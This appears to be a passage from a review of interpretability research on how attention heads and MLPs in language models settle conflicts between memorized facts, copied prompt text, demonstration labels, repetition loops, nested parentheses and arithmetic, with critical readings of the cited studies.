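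Their analysis of the head's weights also suggests that it isn't a general memory head. The directions it writes most strongly correspond to words like "Italy", "Naples" and "pasta", so it seems to specialize in geography. When they applied the same setting to CounterFact, a dataset of facts on many subjects, the model gave fewer memorized and in-context answers and more invalid ones. A second head, in layer 11, had a similar effect on the capitals, but its weights showed no such geographic pattern.

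### Lowering the copied word

Ortu and colleagues used CounterFact to build 10,000 prompts like the iPhone example. On 96% of them, GPT-2 small copies the word from the prompt instead of giving the memorized fact, even though two late attention heads (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11) lower the copied word's score.

The researchers multiplied only one attention weight in each of these two heads, the weight on the false word in the step that predicts the answer. They tried factors of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and 5 worked best. Changing just these two of the model's 33,264 attention weights raised true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three weights raised true answers from 30% to 50%.

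A head's attention weights normally add up to 1. Ortu and colleagues multiplied weights by 5 after that normalization, so a weight of 0.5 would become 2.5, which the head could never produce by itself. As with the negative factor in the capitals experiment, the result shows how the heads affect the answer but is weaker evidence of how close the competition was.

If "Redefine" counts as an instruction, the intervention raised the error rate from 4% to 50%. Ortu and colleagues read the prompts that way in another experiment, which sorted them by how similar the true and false words are in meaning. Models predicted the true word more often when the two were similar, up to almost 45% of the time in Pythia-6.9B. The researchers describe these cases as confusion and found more of them in larger models.

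Ortu and colleagues were surprised that the heads that help the true answer attend mainly to the false word. Copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues identified in the layer 10 head, explains this, because the head attends to whichever word it suppresses. Copy suppression requires no information about Apple or about which statement is true. If this account is right, the head should lower the score of "Apple" in the same way when the prompt already contains the true statement.

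Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by replacing the false word in the first sentence with the true one, so that recall and copying both favoured "Apple". GPT-2 small's share of true answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the heads' attention weights by 5, and below 70% when they multiplied by 10. Pythia-6.9B's share also fell below 70% at a factor of 10, mostly because it continued with "the" or "also". Amplifying heads that target falsehoods should be harmless here, so these heads seem to suppress copying in general. This favours the true answer only when the copied statement is false.

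The effect is specific to these heads. When Campregher and colleagues amplified randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small by factors of up to 10, the model still mostly repeated the false word.

### Recall or another copy

Once the score of "Google" drops far enough, the model outputs the word with the next highest score, and that score may not come from recall. Many CounterFact prompts concern products such as the Honda Aviator or Microsoft Office 2007, whose names contain the right answer. Campregher and colleagues found that 62.3% of the GPT-2 small prompts contained the answer in this way, so the model could give the true answer by copying it from the name.

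They amplified the two heads by a factor of 10 and looked at the two groups of prompts separately:

| GPT-2 small, heads amplified | Number of prompts | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer appears in the subject's name | 6,229 | 71% |
| Answer doesn't appear in the name | 3,771 | 23% |

These percentages amount to roughly 4,400 and 870 true answers, so about five in six of the model's true answers after the intervention came from prompts that already contained the answer. In the second group, 45% of the predictions were neither the true word nor the false one, as expected if the heads remove a candidate without supplying another.

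Some of the apparent competition between memory and the prompt may therefore be competition between two words in the prompt. This doesn't explain everything, since a model still needs some basis for picking "Microsoft" out of the product's name. Pythia-6.9B also depends less on such hints. Only 2,855 of its 10,000 prompts contain the answer, and on the others the intervention still raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%, half the 20-point gain across all the prompts.

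### The influence of wording and topic

The iPhone prompts also encourage copying because their second sentence repeats the first almost word for word. Dotsinski and colleagues kept the false statement but replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 49.8% of these prompts, compared with 5.0% for the repeated sentence. The two sets of prompts differ somewhat, because the researchers kept only questions the model could answer without the false statement. Rewording the prompt, with no change to the model's attention heads, was about as effective as amplifying the heads.

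Combining the question with the amplified heads gave 2,751 true answers and 175 copied ones. Dotsinski and colleagues report this as 94% true answers, but that figure leaves out about 1,400 prompts on which the model predicted neither answer. With those included, the model gave the true answer 64% of the time.

Campregher and colleagues found the same sensitivity to repetition. When both sentences were plain, GPT-2 small gave 412 true answers out of 10,000. When the first sentence had the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google" and the second stayed plain, it gave 2,186. When both began with "Many people know", it gave 10. A large part of the 96% win for copying therefore reflects the repeated sentence pattern, so it isn't a good measure of how strongly GPT-2 small favors its prompt over its memory.

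Dotsinski and colleagues also sorted the GPT-2 small prompts by subject and found that amplifying the two heads made the true answer win on most prompts in only three areas: cars, computers and electronics, and internet and telecoms. Cars and computers make up more than half of the dataset, and their product names are the ones that tend to include the maker's name. The overall figure of 50% therefore depends on which topics the dataset contains.

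Some heads promote different kinds of answer on different topics. In Pythia-6.9B, head 5 in layer 24 promotes the copied word when the answer is a place and the true word when it is a language. Its average contribution over all prompts is close to zero, so a search that ranks heads by their average would miss it. Fouilhé and colleagues cite a related finding by Li, Chen and Tong (2025) that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Labels such as "memory head" may therefore describe a head's behaviour only on the prompts researchers used to find it.

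### Weaker specialization in Llama 3.1 8B

It is also harder to find a few decisive heads in at least one newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favours the copied word, but the contributions to the true word were spread over many heads. Switching off that head, or multiplying the attention of the two heads that most favour the true word by 5, raised true answers only from 15% to 22%.

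The conflict was visible in the model's scores, so Llama may still have competing mechanisms. The researchers consider it possible that many heads each contribute a little, or that they missed the important heads because they searched with the logit lens. The lens showed almost nothing in Llama's first 15 layers, then a jump in the last layer that supplied about half of both words' scores. In either case, the simple method that worked on GPT-2 small gave them little control over the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

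### What decides the outcome across 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They added five other kinds of fact, including book authors and countries' official languages.

The researchers first checked which facts the models know by asking for each one without a contradicting statement in the prompt. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the books' authors. These models had no memorized answer they could produce, so when they repeat a false author from the prompt, it has no such answer to compete with. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of capitals and official languages, so for these facts a contradicting prompt does make two available answers compete.

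Fouilhé and colleagues add that even the weak models preferred the right author to a random alternative at least 50% of the time, which they take as a sign that the models' stored knowledge favours the right answer. But guessing would also give 50%, so rates near 50% are poor evidence for this.

The earlier trend with size mostly held up, with larger models giving memorized answers more often. The rank correlation between size and memorized answers was 0.48 for capitals and 0.81 for authors, though some of the correlation for authors must come from larger models knowing more of them. The effect of a country's frequency was clear in 17 of the 31 models and absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so they may have learned even rare capitals thoroughly. Alternatively, the frequency estimates may be wrong for these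 models, since their training data isn't public and the researchers had to rely on general word counts.

Changing the wording of the final question made a much bigger difference than either of these factors. The false statement stayed the same in all three of these cases:

| Text after the false statement | Memorized answers, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|
| A question and a space for the answer | 0.0% |
| "The capital of Poland is" | 71.0% |
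| "Of course, the capital of Poland is" | 95.0% |

Testing with only the question would suggest that the prompt always overrides memory in this model, while testing with only "Of course" would suggest nearly the opposite. The model can recall the capital, so the 0.0% does not reflect a missing ability. An estimate of which mechanism is stronger applies only to a particular form of prompt, so it's hard to treat any of these figures as the overall strength of the model's memory.

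Other changes to the prompt had effects that simple copying doesn't explain. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting about 128 tokens of text on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised in-context answers from 29% to 93%. Moving the statement to the end of that text, next to the question, lowered them to about 41%, although one might expect the statement to have the most influence there if an induction head were responsible. The same irrelevant text lowered in-context answers by 39 percentage points in the base version of Ministral-3 3B, so the increase isn't a general rule. A coherent passage elaborating on the false claim had a more consistent effect, raising in-context answers in all 31 models, typically by 19 points.

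Stating the falsehood twice brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97% in-context answers. Fouilhé and colleagues also changed the statement to say that Poland's capital is *not* London. This made little difference in Pythia-160M, so the smallest model seems to repeat the city whether the sentence asserts or denies that it is the capital. In Pythia-12B, it reduced in-context answers by 42 points. In-context answers may therefore come from plain copying in the smallest model and from something closer to using the sentence's meaning in Pythia-12B.

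Post-training had no consistent effect. On capitals, it lowered the share of memorized answers by 10 points in the Qwen3 models and by 14 points in the reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but raised it by 41 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3. To keep the comparison fair, Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same raw text and allowed it only ten tokens for its answer. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how the chat and reasoning versions would behave in normal use, where a model may work through the contradiction before answering.

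### Entities named in text and shown in images

Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, respond differently to text that contradicts a memorized fact depending on whether the prompt names the subject or shows a picture of it. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave such models a short text with a false statement about a building, celebrity or artwork, then asked about the same entity, either by name or with a picture. They kept only cases in which the model could identify the entity and recall the fact when nothing contradicted it, so missing knowledge can't explain the results.

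Memorized answers were often far more common when the prompt showed a picture of the subject than when it named the subject. Asked which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B gave the memorized answer for 2% of named buildings and 83% of pictured ones. Asked who made an artwork, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the memorized answer for 4% of named works and 52% of pictured ones. For celebrities' birth years, the gap was close to zero in most models. Gemma-3-27B had almost no gap on any kind of question, and it gave the memorized artist slightly more often when the prompt named the work. Size doesn't explain this, because the larger Qwen and Ministral models still had a gap.

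Paraselli and colleagues explain the difference by timing. When a model recalls a fact, MLPs in its early and middle layers add information about the entity at the entity's own position, and later attention heads move the relevant information to the end of the prompt. If the prompt names the entity, early attention can connect the name with the contradicting statement, which prevents the MLPs from adding the memorized fact. The model needs more layers to recognize a particular building in a picture. By the time it can connect the building with the false statement, the MLPs have already added the memorized fact.

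Ablating the MLPs at the entity's position, five layers at a time, weakened the preference for the memorized answer much more for pictures than for names. That might just mean that the MLPs contribute less to recall for names, so the researchers also blocked attention from the entity's position to the false statement. Blocking it moved the model's preference sharply towards the memorized answer for named entities but changed little for pictures. When they blocked the same attention but held the MLPs' outputs at their usual values, most of the shift for named entities disappeared. Attention to the statement had evidently been reducing what the MLPs contributed.

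This is gating, unlike copy suppression in GPT-2 small, because early attention stops the recall mechanism from promoting its answer in the first place. Someone looking only at the final scores could wrongly conclude that the model didn't know where a named building was.

The claim about timing rests mainly on a further experiment called back-patching. The researchers took the representation of a picture from a late layer and inserted it at the first layer of a new run, which gives the model more layers to process an entity it has already recognized. The model then gave memorized answers almost as rarely as it did for names. However, early layers don't normally receive late-layer representations, and they might recall less just because the input is unfamiliar. The result is convincing only if the patched model can still recall the fact when nothing contradicts it.

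The explanation is also in tension with earlier work it draws on. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) argued that vision-language models often fail to recall facts about pictures because they recognize the entity too late for the early MLPs to help. Paraselli and colleagues' explanation requires the same MLPs to supply the fact before the model has linked the picture to the text. Both could be true, since Paraselli and colleagues excluded the pictures on which recall failed, but then their explanation may apply only to entities that the model recognizes fairly early.

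The effects of changing the prompt were consistent with the timing account. When the false statement came with the same picture as the question, the rate of memorized answers about pictured entities fell close to the rate for named ones. A different picture of the same entity had a weaker effect, which suggests that the two representations have to match early in the computation. When the models were asked to reason step by step, the gap between pictured and named entities stayed at 27 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 31 in Ministral-3-8B. In Gemma-3-12B it shrank to 16, largely because memorized answers about named entities became more common.

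### Memorized text against an instruction

In the capitals experiment, the prompt contains no instruction about which source to use. Memorized text can also determine the output when the prompt does contain one. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues described in 2023, was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one of its tasks, Memo Trap, the model must write a familiar phrase with an unfamiliar ending. In another, Redefine, the prompt gives a well-known symbol or word a new meaning, and the model must answer a question that depends on it. A model that relies on what it has memorized gets both tasks wrong.

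A larger model has usually memorized more, so its memorized facts compete more strongly with the instruction. Ortu and colleagues connect the contest's findings with their own observation that larger models predict the true word more often, even when the prompt starts with "Redefine". They tested models only up to 6.9 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the trend might reverse beyond some size, as Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) reported for some inverse scaling tasks.

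The 2026 results on capitals don't settle this, because their prompts contain a false statement but no instruction to accept it, but they do make a steady decline with size look unlikely. Qwen3-32B, the largest model that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, gave the memorized capital on only 2.1% of prompts that ended with a question, so the prompt can override a well-memorized fact even in a large model. The same model gave the memorized capital 95.2% of the time when "Of course" came before the sentence to be completed.

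## Copying from the prompt when the task asks for something else

In the iPhone prompts, copying competed with a memorized fact, and induction heads accounted for much of the model's tendency to answer "Google". The same heads operate on any text that repeats itself, so copying can also keep a model from following an instruction, continuing a pattern in the prompt's examples, or writing the next sentence of a story.

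### How an induction head finds what to copy

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. An example is the text "Dr Okafor arrived late. Everyone waited for Dr", with each word treated as one token.

1. At "Okafor", a *previous-token head* attends one position back, to "Dr", and adds information about that word to the residual stream. The position now carries a record that "Dr" came just before it.
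2. At the final "Dr", the induction head looks for positions whose record matches the current word. It finds "Okafor", attends to it, and raises its score as the next token.

The circuit completes the sequence [A][B] … [A] with [B]. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) points out that this rule applies whatever A and B are. The rule is useful on most text because names, technical terms and variables in code tend to recur with the same neighbours.

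Neither step checks whether the earlier passage is relevant. After "Ana lives in Oslo. Ben lives in", the final "in" matches the record at "Oslo", and the head promotes "Oslo" although nothing in the text indicates where Ben lives. The model avoids predicting "Oslo" only if some other component outweighs the head.

The 2022 paper also argues that induction heads help models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025). The prompt contained ten examples of four-letter strings, labelled "Foo" if they followed a pattern, such as XHXH, and "Bar" if they were random. Ablating one induction head made little difference, but ablating three or more reduced correct answers on patterned strings by 75% to 77%.

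A drop that large leaves at most a quarter of the answers right, while guessing would get half. The model must therefore have shifted towards "Bar" or produced unusable text. There are signs of both, since it did better on random strings with three heads ablated, and some of its output was broken with more ablated. The heads clearly matter for the task, but the drop probably overstates how much pattern recognition the model lost.

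### Examples with false labels

A model that learns from examples in its prompt can also copy their mistakes. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave eleven models up to 40 labelled examples from each of fourteen text-classification datasets. The labels were all correct in one version and all wrong in a consistent way in another, where a prompt might label every positive film review as negative.

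With 40 examples, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) was 28 percentage points less accurate on the falsely labelled prompts. On tasks with several classes, it chose the false scheme's label about twice as often as it did without examples, which shows that it was following the false labels. A user might want the labels swapped, so it is debatable whether this is an error. Random labels are a cleaner test because they contain no scheme to learn, and they still lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 15 percentage points.

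Using the logit lens, Halawi and colleagues found that examples with right and wrong labels gave similar accuracy in the early layers. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with right labels but fell with wrong ones, and with wrong labels, stopping after layer 16 beat the full model on all but one dataset. They call this *overthinking*. The effect depends on the prompt's wording. On one sentiment dataset, ten of fifteen prompt formats showed the rise and fall, and four did not. Stopping early also helped on most datasets when the labels were right, so false examples can't be the only reason late layers reduce accuracy.

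The researchers then removed either the attention heads or the MLPs from the late layers. These are the average accuracies on falsely labelled prompts, each with a standard error of about 1.5 points:

| Model | Full model | Without late attention heads | Without late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

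Late attention is clearly responsible for part of the loss in GPT-J, but removing it did not help GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three.

Within GPT-J's attention heads, Halawi and colleagues looked for *false induction heads*, which match by category instead of by exact word. Given "beet" to classify, such a head attends to the false label "sport" that followed "tomato" and "garlic". They scored each head by

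score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to all other labels) / (number of classes − 1)

With three classes, a head that gives 0.6 of its attention to labels of the same class and 0.2 to labels of the other two classes scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. The researchers picked the five highest-scoring heads using only a toy task about vegetables, sports and animals. On that task, these heads raised the false label's score by an average of 6.5 points more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the difference averaged about zero.

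Setting the five heads to zero closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples, averaged over the fourteen datasets, and lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points when the examples were right. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. Removing all of GPT-J's late attention heads also closes about 40% of the gap, judging by the model's average accuracies. The five heads therefore seem to cause most of the harm from late attention, and the rest of the gap needs another explanation. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some components, or that zeroing a head disrupts the model enough to hide part of the benefit.

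In a further control, the labels "A" and "B" replaced "Positive" and "Negative", and readings from intermediate layers were no longer better than chance when the prompt contained false examples. This suggests that the earlier correct readings relied on the meanings of "Positive" and "Negative", which the model learned in training. The result fits a competition between what the labels mean and how the examples use them.

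Both answers can also come from the prompt. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models examples of an unnamed arithmetic operation, which the models could only guess at without examples. Corrupting one example lowered accuracy by up to 58 points, and the harm persisted even when seven right examples outnumbered the wrong one. When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, 81% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers followed the corrupted example's rule. (With only three possible operations, chance alone would give about half.)

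Jiao and colleagues could detect both rules in the intermediate layers, and the probabilities of both rose together in the late layers. Some late heads favored the right rule much less once the bad example was present. Masking a few of the heads they identified improved performance by over 10%, so the minority rule wins partly because of how later heads weight the evidence.

### Loops that reinforce themselves

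A model can also start copying from its own output, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next. Once a phrase has appeared twice, an induction head can promote a third copy, which gives the head another match when it promotes the fourth.

*Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) gave Pythia-1.4b the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and always took the most probable next token. The model fell into a loop in 82% of cases. The probability of the next token in the loop rose with each cycle, which makes loops hard to leave even when the model samples tokens at random. For example, sampling leaves a ten-token loop in about 65% of cycles if each token has a probability of 90%, but in about 10% if each has a probability of 99%.

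For each loop, the researchers also built a prompt that contained only the repeated sequence, written twice, and produced the same output. One head in layer 4 and one in layer 9 favoured continuing the loop in both settings. When the loop followed ordinary text, however, the heads became fully active only in the second cycle, although the model was confident from the start. Something else probably starts these loops, and copying then helps keep them going.

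The two settings also differed in what opposed the loop. When the prompt already contained the repeated sequence, a few heads favoured leaving the loop, and did so more strongly with each cycle, which looks like a competition that copying wins. After ordinary text, most heads slightly favoured the loop and none clearly opposed it, so it's hard to identify a losing mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon inferred these roles from a lens fitted to each head's output and did not ablate the heads. In Pythia-70m, the same two heads dominated in both settings, so the distinction may not hold in very small models.

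Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, made the stronger claim that induction heads cause loops by outweighing all other heads. They asked models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token up to 512 times, and the models often continued far beyond the requested number. But the task required copying, and the failure was in not stopping. They also selected as "induction heads" the 2% of heads with the largest effect on a copying task, then measured those heads' share of all heads' effects during repetition. A large share is therefore partly a result of the selection.

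Other evidence suggests that induction heads are only part of the explanation. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that restates the toxicity theory, also describes a kind of repetition that appears very early in training, without a dedicated copying circuit, when attention collapses onto tokens such as line breaks. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) examined MLP neurons linked to repetition. These neurons peak in the same layers as the induction heads in Gemma-2B, but the two don't align strongly in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning models that keep returning to the same argument without repeating exact word sequences, which the [A][B] rule can't explain by itself.

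A model stuck in a loop can often still continue normally, whatever sustains the loop. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that loops depend on a few tokens near their onset, and that correcting two of them can prevent the loop. It is less clear why some models loop more than others. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on repetitive training text with those based on copying circuits, and notes that nobody has compared these explanations across a broad set of independently trained models.

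### Returning the first or the last of many values

The simple induction rule doesn't determine which B to copy when the same A has appeared with many different Bs. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) uses lists with this property. Each list has 46 keys and assigns each key between 3 and 300 values in turn, with the updates for different keys interleaved. For example, the key "visual art" is assigned impressionism, then baroque. The model must return either the first or the latest value of each key, and both tasks use the same lists.

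The researchers tested 54 models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models, and compared the two tasks in the 39 with complete results. Average accuracy on the first value was 94% with three values per key, 96% with 50 and 25% with 300. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per key to 3% with 300. Every model did better overall on the first value than on the latest.

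They classified 5,409 errors on the first value and 9,753 on the latest:

| Type of error | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value returned | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the same key | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value of a different key | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value absent from the list | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Nearly right | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Models almost never invented a value. When they returned a wrong one, it nearly always belonged to the right key, so they had found the relevant items but failed to select the right one by order. In about half of the errors, however, they returned nothing, and those errors don't show that the models had access to the right value.

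Chattaraj and Raj argue that two mechanisms are at work: early values fade as later ones overwrite them, and they also intrude when the model looks for the latest. But a single noisy mechanism would rarely invent values either. Suppose one attention head scores every value of a key, and the right one scores 5 points higher than each of the others. With *N* values, the right one receives

e⁵ / (e⁵ + N − 1)

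of the attention, which is 99% for three values, 75% for 50 and 33% for 300. The head's accuracy would fall as the list grew, and its mistakes would all be values it had seen, without any second mechanism favouring them.

The positions of the wrong answers should help to separate the two accounts. With three values per key, wrong answers came from an average position of 0.12 when the task was to find the latest value and 0.72 when it was to find the first, on a scale from 0 (earliest) to 1. If the three values sit at 0, 0.5 and 1, choosing a wrong one at random would give averages of 0.25 and 0.75, because the right one is excluded. Only the first average therefore suggests a bias beyond chance, towards the earliest value, although Chattaraj and Raj interpret the two averages as opposite biases. With longer lists, both averages moved towards the middle, as they would under random selection.

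Chattaraj and Raj's other evidence for two mechanisms is that accuracy on the two tasks was only weakly correlated across models (0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.49). Model size also predicted resistance to later updates but not to earlier values. These results could reflect two mechanisms or one mechanism with two bottlenecks, and they say behavioural data can't rule out the second explanation. Some odd scores also suggest measurement problems. For example, Llama-3.2-3B found the first value 0% of the time with three values per key and 76% of the time with 300.

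With 200 or more values per key, accuracy on the latest value ranged from above 85% on some lists to below 5% on others, which is the hardest result to explain by simple noise. If a model had an independent 50% chance on each of 46 keys, its score would usually fall between about 35% and 65%, so something common to the whole list must be deciding most of the answers at once. A mechanism that favours early values could sometimes override the retrieval of the latest ones, but the model could also be misreading the request or failing to produce a readable answer. Ablating heads in open models would help to decide between these explanations. If one set of heads promotes the first value and another promotes the latest, the errors come from competition between them, whereas noisy selection is the simpler explanation if the same heads retrieve both.

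## Reliable procedures outweighed by shortcuts

Copying works on most text but fails on some, whereas counting and arithmetic have procedures that always give the right answer. A model may contain something close to one of these procedures while cruder rules determine its output. Rai and colleagues argue that this is why language models fail to close nested parentheses in code.

### Closing one to four parentheses

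Their prompts look like this one, which should continue with three closing parentheses:

```
#print the string 454
print(str(str(454
```

Every model in the study has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so it must pick the right one of the four in a single step. Rai and colleagues wrote a set of prompts for each length, varying only the three-digit number, and tested seven models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. All seven were almost perfect on one and two parentheses, but most failed on longer runs:

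| Model | Three parentheses | Four parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

Size doesn't explain all of this. GPT-2 XL has about four times as many parameters as GPT-2 Medium, yet it gets none of the three-parenthesis prompts right.

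### How reliable each component is

The researchers read each head's and neuron's output as scores over the vocabulary and compared the scores of the four tokens. A component is correct on a prompt if it gives the right token the highest score of the four. It counts as part of a *sound mechanism* if it is correct at least 70% of the time on more than one length. This excludes a head that scores ")))" highest on every prompt, which is always correct on one length without tracking anything about the code.

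Few of CodeLlama-7b's 1,024 heads reach 70% accuracy. Of these, 27 do so on exactly one length, six on two lengths and one on all four. That last head, head 0 in layer 30 (L30H0), is close to 100% accurate on every length, while the whole model averages 96%. L30H0 attends mainly to the name of the first function whose parenthesis is still open.

This comparison slightly favors the head, which only has to rank the right token above three others, while the model must choose it from the whole vocabulary. L30H0 is also in the second-to-last layer and can use everything earlier layers have computed, so it may pass on the count rather than compute it. Still, the right answer does reach the output through this head, and on a few percent of prompts the rest of the model outweighs the head's contribution.

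Most components are far less selective. Neuron 11 in layer 19 of the same model, for example, multiplies a vector that raises ")))" and "))))" and lowers ")". On prompts that need one parenthesis, the multiplier averages −1.04, which reverses the vector and promotes ")". On prompts that need four, it averages 1.29, which promotes "))))" but also ")))". Rai and colleagues call this *noisy promotion*, because the neuron can't raise the right token's score without also raising a wrong one's. If the vector added 0.5 to "))))" and 0.4 to ")))" (invented values), a multiplier of 1.29 would make these 0.65 and 0.52, so the right token would gain only 0.13 on ")))".

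Recall and precision measure each component's selectivity. Here, a component *promotes* a token if it gives that token at least half of its highest score for any token. *Recall* is how often the component promotes a token when that token is correct, and *precision* is how often the token is correct when the component promotes it. Each token is correct on half of the prompts in its test set, so a component that always promoted it would have 100% recall and 50% precision. A few components had high recall, but none had high precision, so even a correct prediction comes from adding up many small margins.

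Rai and colleagues call a mechanism "faulty" if it isn't reliably right across lengths. The label covers heads that always promote the same token, which helps at one length and hurts at the others. It also covers components that respond inconsistently to the prompt, which are closer to noise than to a rival mechanism.

### Turning up the reliable heads

The researchers' method for correcting the errors, RASteer, has three steps:

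1. Sort the components by the number of lengths on which they are at least 70% accurate.
2. Within each of these groups, sort them by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2PR / (P + R).
3. Multiply the output of the top components by a single factor, chosen for each model on a separate set of prompts.

The fix for GPT-2 XL described earlier used ten heads, but five were enough for three parentheses. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% accuracy on every length, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Accuracy on one and two parentheses stayed almost perfect. The same heads and factor worked for all four lengths, so a general push towards longer tokens can't explain the gains.

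However, not all ten boosted heads were sound by the researchers' definition. Only four heads in GPT-2 XL pass 70% on more than one length, so the other six must pass on just one. The five-head result on three parentheses is closer to a test of sound heads alone, because only one of the five passes on just one length.

Scaling up neurons helped much less. In GPT-2 XL, scaling up 60 neurons had no effect on the three-parenthesis task. Rai and colleagues suggest that neurons are too constrained, since a fixed vector can serve at most two lengths, one with a positive multiplier and one with a negative. They also suggest that neurons may need other components to act on their output.

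They also tried choosing heads by activation patching, which finds heads that matter to the task even if they only act through later ones. This worked about as well as RASteer in models with more than a billion parameters, but not in smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, adding five heads that act at earlier positions to the ten RASteer heads cut accuracy on four parentheses from about 100% to 4%. If the heads' effects simply added up at the output, scaling up five additional useful heads should not have lowered accuracy. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of the seven major open models they studied. Even a single head scaled by 1.6 may therefore have less than 1.6 times its usual effect after the next layer.

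In Pythia-6.9b, the two ways of choosing heads led to two sets of four with no head in common, and scaling up either set raised accuracy on four parentheses to about 100%. The model seems to have more than one route to the right answer. (It already got 83% of these prompts right, so this is a smaller rescue than GPT-2 XL's.)

Scaling heads at every position might damage other abilities, so Rai and colleagues scaled up the top 20 heads in three of the models and ran them on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems. CodeLlama went from 30.5% to 29.9% (one problem fewer), Pythia from 10.4% to 11.0% (one more) and Llama2 from 11.6% to 17.1% (nine more). With up to 60 heads scaled, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 points. These results are reassuring for the three models tested, but the GPT-2 models score 0% on HumanEval even without steering, so the test can't detect damage in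 the family where steering had some of its largest effects.

Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the method's success. The prompts used to test the heads differ from those used to choose them only in a three-digit number, and programmers rarely write nested calls like `str(str(str(`. The heads may track open parentheses in general or only in this template.

### Arithmetic as a sum of partial rules

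The same method gave mixed results on arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =", where the answer is a single token. The table shows accuracy before and after scaling up 30 heads:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.5% → 17.5% | 19.7% → 23.7% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 25.4% → 31.7% | 0% → 2.5% | 14.4% → 34.7% | 19.9% → 34.8% |
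| Llama3-8b | 82.3% → 84.3% | 87.9% → 88.0% | 74.1% → 80.1% | 78.2% → 79.9% |

Arithmetic has no equivalent of the four lengths, so Rai and colleagues ranked heads by recall alone. Because they did not test the boosted heads for soundness, Pythia's 20-point gain in multiplication is weaker evidence that shortcuts had outweighed a reliable procedure.

A model may have no reliable procedure to boost. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, and concluded that the models do arithmetic with a *bag of heuristics*, a large collection of partial rules. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to account for most of the model's performance.

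Many of these neurons follow a recognizable rule. One activates on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a particular digit or two equal operands. No single rule determines an answer, but their combined effects can. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule.

The following table uses invented scores for "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. The first rule belongs to the neuron just described, and the others are of types the researchers found. The last rule shouldn't apply to 158, but its neuron is slightly active by mistake.

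| Rule | 158 | 168 | 148 | 157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Result is between 160 and 190 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **2.5** | **1** | **1** |
| **Total if the remainder rule is inactive** | **2** | **2.5** | **1** | **1** |

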